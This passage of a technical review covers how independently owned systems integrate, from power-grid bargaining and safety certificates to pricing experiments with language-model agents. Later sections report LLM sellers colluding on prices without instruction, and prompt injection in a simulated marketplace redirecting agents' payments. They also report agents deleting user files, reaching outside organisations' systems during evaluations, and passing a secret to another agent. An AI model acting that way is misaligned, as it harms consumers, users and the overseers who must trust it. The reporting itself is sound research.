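|---|---|---|---|
| No power management | – | 104.9 W | – |
| Designed by hand | 0.01 | 95.3 W | 9.2% |
| Learned | 0.01 | 96.1 W | 8.4% |
| Learned | 0.05 | 92.7 W | 11.6% |

The savings came mostly at moderate loads, when the unmanaged server answered much faster than necessary. At one point it used about 109 W to respond in 350 milliseconds, while the hand-designed policy used about 97 W and took 900 milliseconds, still within the target. With the higher ε, the learned policy's performance was 20–30% worse. The hand-designed policy required about a week of measurements, compared with 12 hours of data for the learned ones.

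These results are for one server, although Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008) later built a prototype for data centres that also switched servers off. More importantly, the two managers did not bargain. One administrator set a common goal, and the power manager adjusted to whatever the performance manager did, an approach Kephart and colleagues call "negotiation-free". They left open whether negotiation would improve on this.

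Even this much sharing may be impossible between companies. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009) point out in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* that designers often can't see all the modules they need to coordinate, for instance when an application runs on someone else's cloud platform.

### Bargaining over surplus electricity

When two owners have no common goal, each needs a reason to agree. Suppose the grid's battery is full on a cold evening, and the plant's surplus electricity will cost the grid €100. The plant could avoid the surplus by heating its water tank in the afternoon, which would cost it an extra €40. Each side's fallback, or what it gets without a deal, is a €100 loss for the grid and no extra cost for the plant.

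The grid could pay the plant to heat the tank early. Any payment between €40 and €100 leaves both better off. The total gain is always €60, and the payment only determines how they share it. Suppose both sides state their figures and agree to a payment halfway between them. The outcome then depends on what they state:

| Plant's stated cost | Grid's stated loss | Payment | Plant's gain | Grid's gain |
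|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 (true) | €100 (true) | €70 | €30 | €30 |
| €80 | €100 (true) | €90 | €50 | €10 |
| €40 (true) | €70 | €55 | €15 | €45 |
| €80 | €70 | No deal | €0 | €0 |

Each side gains by misreporting if the other is honest. If both misreport as in the last row, no payment seems to suit both, and they lose the whole €60.

The risk of losing the deal doesn't necessarily stop the plant from overstating its cost. Suppose the plant knows only that the grid's loss is equally likely to be anything from €40 to €100, and the grid always reports its loss truthfully. The plant gains €15 on average if it states its true cost of €40, but it does best by stating €60. A third of the deals then fail, but the plant's average gain rises to €20. The grid's average gain falls from €15 to less than €7, so their combined gain falls by more than €3 an evening.

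The grid could instead offer a fixed payment of €65 and let the plant accept or refuse. The plant would then have no reason to misstate its cost, since its answer can't change the payment. But on days when the plant's cost is between €65 and €100, it would refuse even though a deal could benefit both.

### What a mediator can and cannot fix

Honest bargaining can also miss the best result. Suppose the heating network could warm its pipes an hour early, so that its demand for heat rises gradually and the surplus never occurs. If this costs €10, the total gain is €90 instead of €60. The grid and the plant won't find this solution if they negotiate only with each other and don't know about it.

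An agreement between two systems can also harm a third. If heating the tank early left it too cool the next morning, the heating network might have to spend €80 on a backup boiler. The grid and the plant would still gain €60 between them, but the three systems together would lose €20.

Bellman and colleagues write that a third party could find a better solution than systems with information only about their own side, although it would also lack complete information and full control. In the example, a mediator that collected options from all three systems could find the heating network's cheaper one. But the mediator would depend on the systems' reports. If the heating network reported a cost of €50 instead of €10, the mediator would choose the plant's €40 option and waste €30.

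A mediator helps more reliably when every system gains and can check the result. For instance, it could tell the two cameras stuck facing south in the earlier example to turn north at the same time. Each would then earn 10 instead of 6 and could confirm the improvement from its own reward, so neither would need to rely on the other's claims.

### Limits that no deal may cross

Bellman and colleagues limit what systems can bargain away with a rule from biology that they call viability. Any compromise must leave each partner able to survive and try to improve again. In their 2018 overview, they give related guarantees: integrated systems should still perform their most important functions well enough, come to no harm and have some prospect of benefiting. A system may still agree to perform worse for a set time.

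To apply this rule, a system needs a model of itself that separates what it can give up from what it must protect. Suppose the plant's water tank must stay at 60 °C or above. On most evenings the deal leaves it at 65 °C, and the plant can compare the payment with its costs. On an exceptionally cold day the deal would leave it at 55 °C, so the plant should refuse even if the grid offers €1,000. The controller must therefore check its limits before it considers the payment.

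This protects the plant from a bargaining program that treats everything as having a price, but it also gives the plant's owner another way to misreport. The grid has no access to the tank's temperature, so the owner could claim the tank was near its limit and hold out for a higher payment. Verifying the claim would require a trusted measurement, such as a reading from a sealed thermometer.

The rule also doesn't settle what happens when two partners' limits are incompatible. In the simulated cold spell, the house could not meet both its residents' minimum temperature and its power limit. If the power limit had been essential to the district's survival, no compromise would have satisfied the rule.

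### Disconnecting

Systems sometimes do best to separate. If the plant's cost of heating the tank early rises from €40 to €110, no payment can benefit both sides, and they should end the arrangement. Ending it only returns them to their fallbacks, though, because the surplus still reaches the grid.

A system may need the cooperation of others to leave a group. For example, a truck travelling in a convoy at 80 km/h, 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead, is less than half a second away from it. To drive independently with a two-second gap, the truck would need 44 metres. If it slows by 5 km/h, opening this gap takes about 25 seconds, and the vehicles behind it must slow down too. The convoy should therefore settle how vehicles will leave before it lets them join, and have a fallback that works even if the radio fails.

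Power engineers already plan for what Frey and colleagues describe as "island mode", in which a small grid disconnects from the main one and supplies itself. They cite one project that proposed controlling a district's batteries and heat pumps so that the district could do this every day. Disconnection can also change which control methods work. Some methods let appliances react independently to the grid's frequency, but they need large numbers of appliances to take part, so they don't work for a single house in island mode. A house that relies on one of these methods and might disconnect would need a second method of control.

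An attacker could also easily drive out a system that leaves whenever its performance falls. The 2021 review describes "attack-oriented" integration, in which someone introduces a system to disrupt another one until it gives up its connections.

The 2021 review offers no tested rule for when to leave or rejoin, because it had no studies of deliberate disconnection to draw on. Such a rule is hard to write because disconnection can have opposite effects, as the blackouts described earlier show. It helped contain the 2003 blackout but helped spread the 2025 one. A plant that measures only its own voltage can't tell which effect its disconnection will have.

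## Testing a combination that keeps changing

Engineers normally test whether systems work together before putting them into service. This is less useful when owners keep adding, updating and removing systems, because the tested combination may no longer exist.

### Why tests before deployment fall short

Suppose 20 systems affect one another, and each may run any of three versions. They can form 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. At one test per second, testing them all would take 110 years. If any system may also be absent, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations.

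Engineers can run far fewer tests if they look only for conflicts between two systems. They then need to try each version of each system with each version of every other, which makes 1,710 pairings. One test of all 20 systems covers 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. But as with telephone features, some conflicts appear only when three or more systems are involved. Someone would also have to bring 20 systems with different owners into one laboratory.

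Test results also go out of date. Suppose there are 20 systems, and each owner changes its system about every 60 days, at random times. The combination then changes every three days on average, and a test programme that takes a week has about a 10% chance of finishing before the next change. Learning systems can change at every step, without a new version number.

In 2018 Bellman and colleagues concluded that standard integration and testing were no longer feasible for such systems, since their goals, behaviour, relationships and membership all change. Testing each system alone is still worthwhile, because bugs in a company's own software contributed to both the Skype and Gmail outages. But such tests can't show how a system will behave when it interacts with systems its engineers have never seen.

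### Tests on running systems

One response is to retest the combination whenever it changes. *Autonomous Real-time Software & Systems Testing* (2017) argues that when an unknown device joins a network or a truck joins a platoon, the original system expands and needs testing again.

Heck and colleagues proposed in 2016 having systems run such tests autonomously. In their overviews of the field, Bellman and colleagues describe mutual testing as extending security into continuous testing. A partner that has proved its identity may still malfunction, so the other systems would keep checking that it works. Neither overview reports results from such tests.

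Mutual tests would use the versions in service and would need few runs. If each of the 20 systems tested every other, there would be 380 tests, and only 38 would have to be repeated after a change to one system. However, tests of pairs can miss a joint influence, such as that of the two robotic arms that must grip a workpiece at the same height.

Testing a system in service may also do harm. In *A Model for the Measurement of the Runtime Testability of Component-Based Systems*, Gonzalez, Piel and Gross (2009) warn of unwanted effects on the system's state or the outside world. For example, if the power grid tests whether the heat and power plant can cut its electrical output by 0.8 MW, the heating network loses 1 MW of heat. A simulated request would avoid this but would test only the plant's software, not its boiler or valves.

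### Measuring integration status

A system can also monitor how well it fits into the combination without running special tests. Gruhl, Tomforde and Sick (2018), in *Aspects of Measuring and Evaluating the Integration Status of a (Sub-)System*, address how to measure this while the system runs. According to the 2021 review by Bellman and colleagues, this work looks for measurable qualities of integration status and assesses that status against several criteria. The criteria can conflict, and a system's own goals may differ from those of the whole.

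The result can therefore depend on how the system combines the criteria. Suppose the grid compares two arrangements, scoring each from 0 to 1 on performance and robustness. Relying on the plant's advance notice scores 0.9 for performance but 0.5 for robustness, because the notice may not arrive. Relying on the battery alone scores 0.7 for performance and 0.8 for robustness. If performance counts for 70% of the total, relying on the notice wins by 0.78 to 0.73. With equal weights, the battery wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

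The 2021 review did not settle this weighing and found that researchers still needed baselines and use cases to validate the proposed measures. Gruhl and Tomforde co-wrote the review, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a validation of their own work.

Even a validated measure could give false reassurance if it covered only current performance. Skype would have scored well after most monthly Windows updates before August 2007. A measure could have revealed the danger only if it included how much extra load the network could absorb, which normal operation doesn't show until that load arrives.

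### How conditional safety certificates work

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let experts do most of the safety analysis in advance and leave only certain checks to the running systems. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, developed them for systems that connect at runtime. The institute says on its web page *ConSerts* that it is "virtually impossible" to complete a safety case for such a combination during development. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

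Each certificate lists the guarantees a system can give if certain conditions hold. Some conditions are demands, which the guarantees of other systems must meet. Others are runtime evidence, such as a temperature or position that the system checks during operation. Safety experts or an authorised body examine the whole argument before they issue the certificate. With 20 systems and three versions of each, they would examine 60 certificates instead of 3.5 billion combinations.

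*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) explains the method with a tractor and a round baler, a machine that rolls cut hay or straw into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is big enough, the baler stops the tractor and ejects the bale. Products of this kind were already on sale, but they worked only for particular pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together.

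The baler's manufacturer would prepare a certificate in four steps:

1. Responsibility: By agreement within the industry, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole combination while the baler is in control.
2. Hazards: The manufacturer works out what could go wrong. For instance, the tractor might start moving by itself while someone is standing near it.
3. Risk: A standard for agricultural machinery sets how reliable the protection must be. This depends on how severe the injury could be, whether people could avoid it and how often they are exposed. Near houses, where people might be at risk for 1–10% of the operating time, the protection must reach level d. Elsewhere, at 0.1–1%, the less strict level c is enough.
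4. Guarantees: The manufacturer defines several levels of operation and the conditions for each.

A simplified certificate for the baler might look like this:

| Operation that the baler can guarantee to be safe | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full automation everywhere | The tractor guarantees level d protection against starting by itself |
| Full automation away from houses | The tractor guarantees at least level c, and a satellite position and map show no houses nearby |
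| No automatic steering or starting from a standstill | None |

When the farmer connects the machines, their software compares the baler's demands with the tractor's guarantees. If the tractor guarantees level c and the field is remote, the second row applies and the baler can use full automation. If the machines move to a field beside a playground, their position no longer meets the condition, so the baler falls back to the third row and the driver has to steer. If the tractor guaranteed level d, full automation could continue there.

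The position check must be reliable, because a wrong map could switch on full automation beside the playground. Schneider and colleagues assume that engineers can make it so.

### Matching and monitoring the certificates

*Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's guide for engineers, distinguishes the check made when systems connect from the checks made while they operate. The first check establishes whether the systems could ever work together safely, and the later ones establish whether they can do so now.

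When components connect, a demand and a guarantee match only if they concern the same type of service and have compatible values. If a robot demands distance readings within 5 milliseconds, a sensor that guarantees them within 3 milliseconds matches, but one that guarantees them within 8 does not. For some quantities, such as range, the guaranteed value must instead be at least as high as the demanded one, so a sensor that covers distances up to 5 metres meets a demand for 4 metres.

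During operation, each system runs a monitor that collects evidence and its partners' current guarantees. The calculation of guarantees starts with systems that depend on no others and works up to the one in charge, such as the baler. If a sensor fails, every guarantee that depends on it can change.

The monitor takes a majority vote over several recent readings, so one faulty reading doesn't stop the machine. But the vote also delays the response to a real fault. With a window of three readings, the monitor withdraws a guarantee only after two bad ones. At one reading per second, the baler could keep steering for a second after the first bad reading.

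These checks use only simple logic, so small processors can run them. Schmidt developed a tool that generates the monitors automatically and tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing case.

### What the certificates cannot cover

Conditional certificates cover only the circumstances that engineers foresaw. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as turning an unknown context into a series of foreseen variants. Skype's engineers could have included a demand about simultaneous restarts in a certificate only if they had recognised the danger. Certificates therefore can't replace influence detection, though a newly detected influence could become a condition in the next version of a certificate.

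Schneider and colleagues' method also needs one system to direct the others and be responsible for the result, because safety depends on what the systems do together. The baler can do this, but the plant, the heating network and the grid have no system in that role.

Mutual influences cause a related problem. Under the rules in *Overture*, a system can join only if systems already in the combination meet its demands. If the grid's and the plant's guarantees depend on each other, neither system can join first. Rudolph's cameras had a similar restriction.

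Learning makes guarantees harder to justify. According to the 2024 paper, engineers cannot get strong evidence that a component built with machine learning will always work as intended. Schneider and colleagues recommend making separate, simpler parts responsible for safety. For example, a fixed limiter could enforce a guarantee that the plant's output won't rise too quickly, whatever the plant's controller learns.

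Like the common middleware described earlier, the certificates depend on shared formats and protocols. The 2024 paper calls the lack of these a significant obstacle, though agricultural manufacturers at least have an industry body and shared interfaces to build on.

### Use on drones and an alternative for cars

In 2015 Schneider and colleagues wrote that the certificates were not yet mature enough. By 2024, Fraunhofer IESE had been studying and applying them for more than ten years. *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most developed applications, a fleet of search-and-rescue drones from the EU-funded SESAME project.

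Each drone's certificate combines the accuracy of its navigation with the estimated reliability of its propulsion, communication and power supply. In the best case, the drone can continue and take on extra tasks. Otherwise it may continue with only its own task, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. Another component combines the fleet's results and determines whether the remaining drones can complete the mission.

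If an attacker sends a drone false satellite signals, the drone can work out its position with help from nearby drones. The certificate has a separate navigation level for this, accurate to 0.75 metres instead of 0.5.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the system in simulation and in the field, and report an availability of 91% and an accuracy of 99.8% for the search-and-rescue algorithm. These figures don't show how much the certificates contributed, because they reflect several technologies, including programs that estimate the risk of failure and check whether camera images resemble the training data. The same project developed the platform and its certificates, so the drones never had to connect with an unfamiliar system.

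*CoSafe* (2026) describes a different kind of runtime protection, for self-driving cars. The method uses a map and sensor data from a roadside unit to examine the planned paths of several cars together. It leaves safe plans alone and replaces unsafe ones with paths that are compatible with one another. If each car corrected its own plan separately, two cars might swerve into the same gap.

*CoSafe* checks what the cars are about to do, so it doesn't require certifying everything their software might learn. But the owners must let an outside system override their cars, and the cars are protected only within the roadside unit's coverage.

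### The evidence in the 2021 review

The 2021 review by Bellman and colleagues is the most systematic survey of research on self-integration. They searched ten conferences, workshops and journals for publications since 2000 that contained "integration" and at least one of the words "software", "application" and "system". They found 187 publications and kept 82 that described how several agents integrate, with at least one agent changing its integration at runtime.

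This selection represents the SISSY community better than the wider subject. The SISSY workshop supplied 31 of the 82 publications, and the review's 11 authors include two of the workshop's founders. By design, the review omits related terms such as "self-assembly" and "dynamic composition", along with most research on multi-agent systems, machine learning and software engineering. For example, it doesn't cover most of the work on coordination graphs.

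The search also missed relevant work within its own field. It found nothing in SASO, which the review calls the main conference for self-adaptive and self-organising systems. The review suggests that workshops held alongside the conference had attracted the relevant papers. Its discussion of testing doesn't mention conditional safety certificates, although one of the journals searched had published an article on them in 2013. The review therefore identifies gaps only in the research it selected, and other fields may already have filled some of them.

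The evidence in the selected studies is thin. Most assessed integration qualitatively, and surprisingly few, according to the review, considered how systems could use learning to improve their integration. The review also found no way to give users guarantees about a system that can change its own behaviour, goals and interactions, and no research on how one system could infer another's goals from a record of the other system's actions.

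The review nevertheless concludes that the basic technology is in place, because publications often consider architecture, adaptation and resilience together. This is weak evidence, because papers can discuss these topics together without showing that the methods work, and the same analysis found that few publications dealt with metrics.

Bellman and colleagues call for a common test environment that works across fields, where researchers can compare different methods and developers can move from simulation to live operation. Most existing testbeds served a single field, such as drones or smart grids. The experiments described earlier, on Rudolph's cameras, the simulated houses and Mauser's heat and power plant, each had their own tasks and measures of success, so their results can't show which method integrates systems best.

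SESAME has since filled part of this gap for robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, the project developed executable mission descriptions that guide work from design to deployment. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe libraries of test scenarios that engineers can adapt for other applications. These tools could help researchers compare ways of coordinating robots, but they don't provide a common test for robots, power plants and traffic lights.

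Testing of influence detection has progressed further. Papadopoulos and Psannis used unconnected pairs of agents, which are test cases with a known answer. Measures of integration status need similar test cases. For example, researchers could build simulated combinations that perform equally well in normal operation but have different amounts of spare capacity, then check whether a measure identifies the fragile ones before they fail.

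## How AI agents from different developers affect one another

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by sending email, editing code or placing orders. Agents from different firms can affect each other in the same ways as older systems. Two retailers' pricing agents react to each other's prices. A supplier's agent writes to an inbox that a customer's agent reads, and shopping agents read websites that sellers' agents write. Coding agents from several companies may change the same software library, or slow each other down by using the same busy computing service.

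*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a firm may mistakenly think it controls every agent in its system because it expects its customers and suppliers to be people. If a customer starts using an AI browser, or a supplier has an agent handle its correspondence, the system then includes an agent the firm doesn't control, and the firm may not notice.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

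The best field evidence comes from adaptive pricing software that predates these agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The programs learn from past sales, costs and competitors' prices. Stations must disclose their prices, so the programs can track competitors' prices closely.

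The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

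Stations that bought the software may already have differed from the others. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help to pay for new technology. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors.

The comparison between small markets is more informative about interaction. In markets where all two or three stations adopted the software, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did, but they did not rise where only some stations adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by forecasting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. Where every station adopted it, stations became no more likely to follow a rival's price increase, but more likely to answer a price cut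 immediately with their own, which leaves a station that expects this response little to gain from cutting its price.

This evidence is open to several objections. The method probably mislabels some stations, and it would also mislead if a brand's headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy. The estimates have also changed since Assad's earlier working paper, which put the rise at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted.

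The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that it is also unclear whether rival stations used the same software. If they did, one vendor's program may have used data from both and coordinated their prices. If they used different products, the programs may have reached high prices just by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies, so the owners may not have planned any coordination.

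### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models would also keep prices high. Two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 rounds and could not exchange messages. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of both prices and of its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

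Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. Agents whose instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents whose instructions repeated the goal of profit instead charged more, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price.

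To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so the notes affected its behaviour. The researchers also told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones. This should have lowered prices by making undercutting more attractive, but the average price stayed at 1.69.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also cite an Andon Labs experiment in which agents that could communicate did so to collude.

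These pricing experiments did not mix models from different developers, although one gave the two sellers different instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four developers' models in the same market. Each of the four sellers ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning off or at the minimum. Lee deliberately made the sellers competitors, and they could not communicate and were not instructed to coordinate.

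With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee measured the outcome by profit:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. It can be negative if prices are very low, or so high that customers stop buying. Each combination of sellers ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table covers the last 50 rounds.

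| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
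| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing developers did not reliably restore competition. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the most collusive combination was a mixed one. Customers did best with one seller of each kind, where the average price was close to the competitive level. That reduction in collusion is not statistically significant after the paper's own correction for seven comparisons, although Lee calls it significant.

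The results on price stability are clearer. Prices settled in at least 14 of 20 runs in every market without GPT-5 nano, and in at most five of 20 in every market with it. One participant's way of reacting can keep the whole system from settling, as with the coupled controllers described earlier.

Lee also found that the seller that keeps prices high does not earn the most. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, lowered its price over the first 30 rounds and usually settled higher than the others. Its rivals then priced a few cents below it and took some of its customers. After round 30, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In Fish and colleagues' market with different instructions, the cheaper seller also made more money. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of itself would therefore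 get a poor estimate of what the agent will earn.

The weak response to undercutting also raises doubts about calling this "collusion". In economic theory, colluding sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut. Fish and colleagues found price reactions that fit this account, but in Lee's markets a seller could often undercut Gemini or Claude without any response. Some of the high prices may reflect bad pricing rather than collusion. Lee also used small, cheap models, so the results are not a ranking of the four developers.

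Results from other experiments differ on whether diversity helps. *Institutional AI* (2026) had pairs of firms run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose how much to produce. Lee reports that mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. Forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested simpler learning programs in two-seller markets, where mixing did help. Prices rose above the competitive level only when a type of program called UCB faced a copy of itself.

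### Agents that buy, sell and bargain

Pricing agents affect one another only through prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built for Microsoft, in which agents also talk to each other. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers look for meals or building work from agents for 300 businesses. The agents search a directory, exchange messages, make offers and pay through software the researchers designed for the purpose.

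The main measure is consumer welfare, the total value that customers receive minus what they pay. A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a customer wants tacos and free parking and values the meal at $40. An $18 meal adds $22 to welfare if the restaurant offers both, but subtracts $18 if it has no free parking.

Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, but they report results for each model separately. The study is therefore evidence about agents that represent different parties, not about groups that mix agents from different developers.

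The agents often cooperated well. When the directory supplied the three best matches, several models came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary search, the stronger models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu. Connecting the agents helped because the models could ask the businesses' agents about amenities, which the customers had no information about. The accompanying web page, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that GPT-5 achieved a welfare of about 2,000 out of a possible 2,200 with three search results.

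When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. If real customers' agents behaved like this, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food. The simulated businesses did not adapt, so the experiment could not show them competing on speed, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

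Bargaining experiments have since paired models from different developers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers with private information in a supply chain, and measured how they divided the surplus, the total gain from a deal. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 kept 37.9% of the surplus when the seller was a copy of itself, but 54.7% against the other developers' models. Gemini did best against the other developers' models, keeping 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Qwen sellers kept 33.6% against GPT-5.2 but only 21.0% against Gemini. How well an agent bargains therefore depends on its partner, and a firm could lose money when a supplier switches to another developer's model.

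Similar agents may be more likely to reach a deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers and sellers struck deals more often when their models came from the same family than from different ones, with GPT-4o mini the only exception.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Reaching agreement is good when a customer needs a meal and bad when rivals are setting prices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

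| Failure | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two firms' coding agents repair the same fault in a shared library, and their changes clash |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two agents flood a busy computing service with repeated requests, and both wait longer |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Two sellers' agents keep prices high |

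Hammond and colleagues argue that agents could still come into conflict even if each served its owner faithfully, because the owners' interests may diverge. They also point out that developers test their systems in isolation. In early 2025 they considered groups of advanced agents still fairly rare, and most of their categories describe possible outcomes without indicating how often they occur.

Some failures don't fit this scheme well. For example, customers' agents that accept the first offer are cooperating with a business, but badly. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their goals.

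### Incidents outside the laboratory

Documented harm from AI agents mostly involves simpler failures than a clash between two firms' agents, such as a single agent deleting its own user's files. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and the most common harm was lost data, with 32 cases. Coding agents account for more of the 199 incidents than any other kind of agent.

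*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of these involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this 24% reflects which events people disclose, not how risky agents are in use. Harm between separately owned agents may be especially easy to miss, because each owner sees only one side of it and a slow service or a poor price looks like an ordinary problem.

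Agents can affect one another even when nobody planned to connect them. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how isolated agents came to coordinate by writing on a third party's wiki. In a model that Marzo and colleagues fitted to the same records, each new agent copies what it sees on the wiki, with a probability proportional to how common it is. If one page holds three reports and another holds one, the next agent has a three-in-four chance of choosing the first. This copying is enough to explain why a few pages collected most of the reports.

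At the UK AI Security Institute, agents used a code repository as a message board and left each other instructions. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which agents under evaluation reached other organisations' real systems. These cases show that agents can communicate through a shared place to write and that tests can affect outside organisations. But each began with a single organisation's tests, so they are weak evidence about how different developers' agents treat each other.

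*Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) includes an example of two agents with different owners. In September 2026, someone posted about asking their personal assistant, Instinct, to get a Netflix code from their sister's Instinct assistant. It is unclear from the joking post whether the sister had agreed. The agents cooperated usefully if she had, but otherwise hers gave away a secret because another agent asked for it. Both agents were the same product, so even this case did not involve different developers.

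### When agents share a model

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another. If many firms build their agents on the same model, that model is a common cause of the agents' behaviour, as the time of day was for the cold store and the power grid. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of agent networks.

Suppose ten firms' purchasing agents each have a 1% chance of accepting a certain fake invoice. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten accept it is practically zero. If they run the same model and always react identically, the chance is 1%. Each firm's risk is 1% either way, so no firm can detect the difference by testing its own agent.

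Lee's markets contain a real example. All the Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets they stayed there. At that price each seller earned about 0.03 a round, compared with 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. By Lee's demand formula, one seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54. The agents described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Because every seller had started at the same price, none of them saw a cheaper rival do better. When two of the four sellers were Claude agents, which opened at 2.50, only one market in 20 ended with prices that high.

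Attackers can exploit a shared model too. In the Magentic Marketplace, some businesses hid instructions to customers' agents in their own descriptions, a method called prompt injection. This could redirect all payments to the dishonest business when the agents ran GPT-4o or either of two smaller open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Text that manipulates one firm's agent may therefore work on every other firm's agent that runs the same model. Using several developers' models would limit the damage from such an attack, but not from weaknesses that the models share, such as the tendency of agents from all the developers to take the first offer.

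A developer can also change many firms' agents at once by updating a model. If the model's service fails, all the agents that rely on it stop, and when the service returns they may overload it with repeated requests, as Skype's users did in 2007. A firm can keep another developer's model in reserve, but it should test that model with the agents it will interact with, because mixing models can change how a market behaves. Prices settled in 19 of 20 markets when all four sellers used Claude, but in only three of 20 when two of the four used GPT-5 nano instead.

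## Connecting AI agents and detecting influence between them

Companies can use two open standards to connect their AI agents to other systems. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another, which may belong to a different company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data, such as a search engine or a customer database. Together they provide much of the common middleware that Tomforde and colleagues assumed in 2016, but neither was designed to detect how connected agents affect one another.

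### One exchange under Agent2Agent

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contains a sample description of a route-planning agent that belongs to a mapping company. Suppose a furniture shop's agent wants it to plan a day's deliveries. The exchange would go like this:

1. Finding the agent: The shop's agent downloads a file called an agent card from a fixed place on the mapping company's website. It could also get the card from a catalogue.
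2. Reading the card: The card names the company, the addresses that accept requests and the permitted ways of logging in. It also lists the agent's skills, with example requests and file formats. If the company has signed the card, the shop's software can check the signature with the company's public key.
3. Authenticating: The sample card requires a login through Google's identity service. The shop obtains its credentials outside the protocol, and its agent attaches them to every request. The mapping company's server must check them each time, and it decides what the shop may do.
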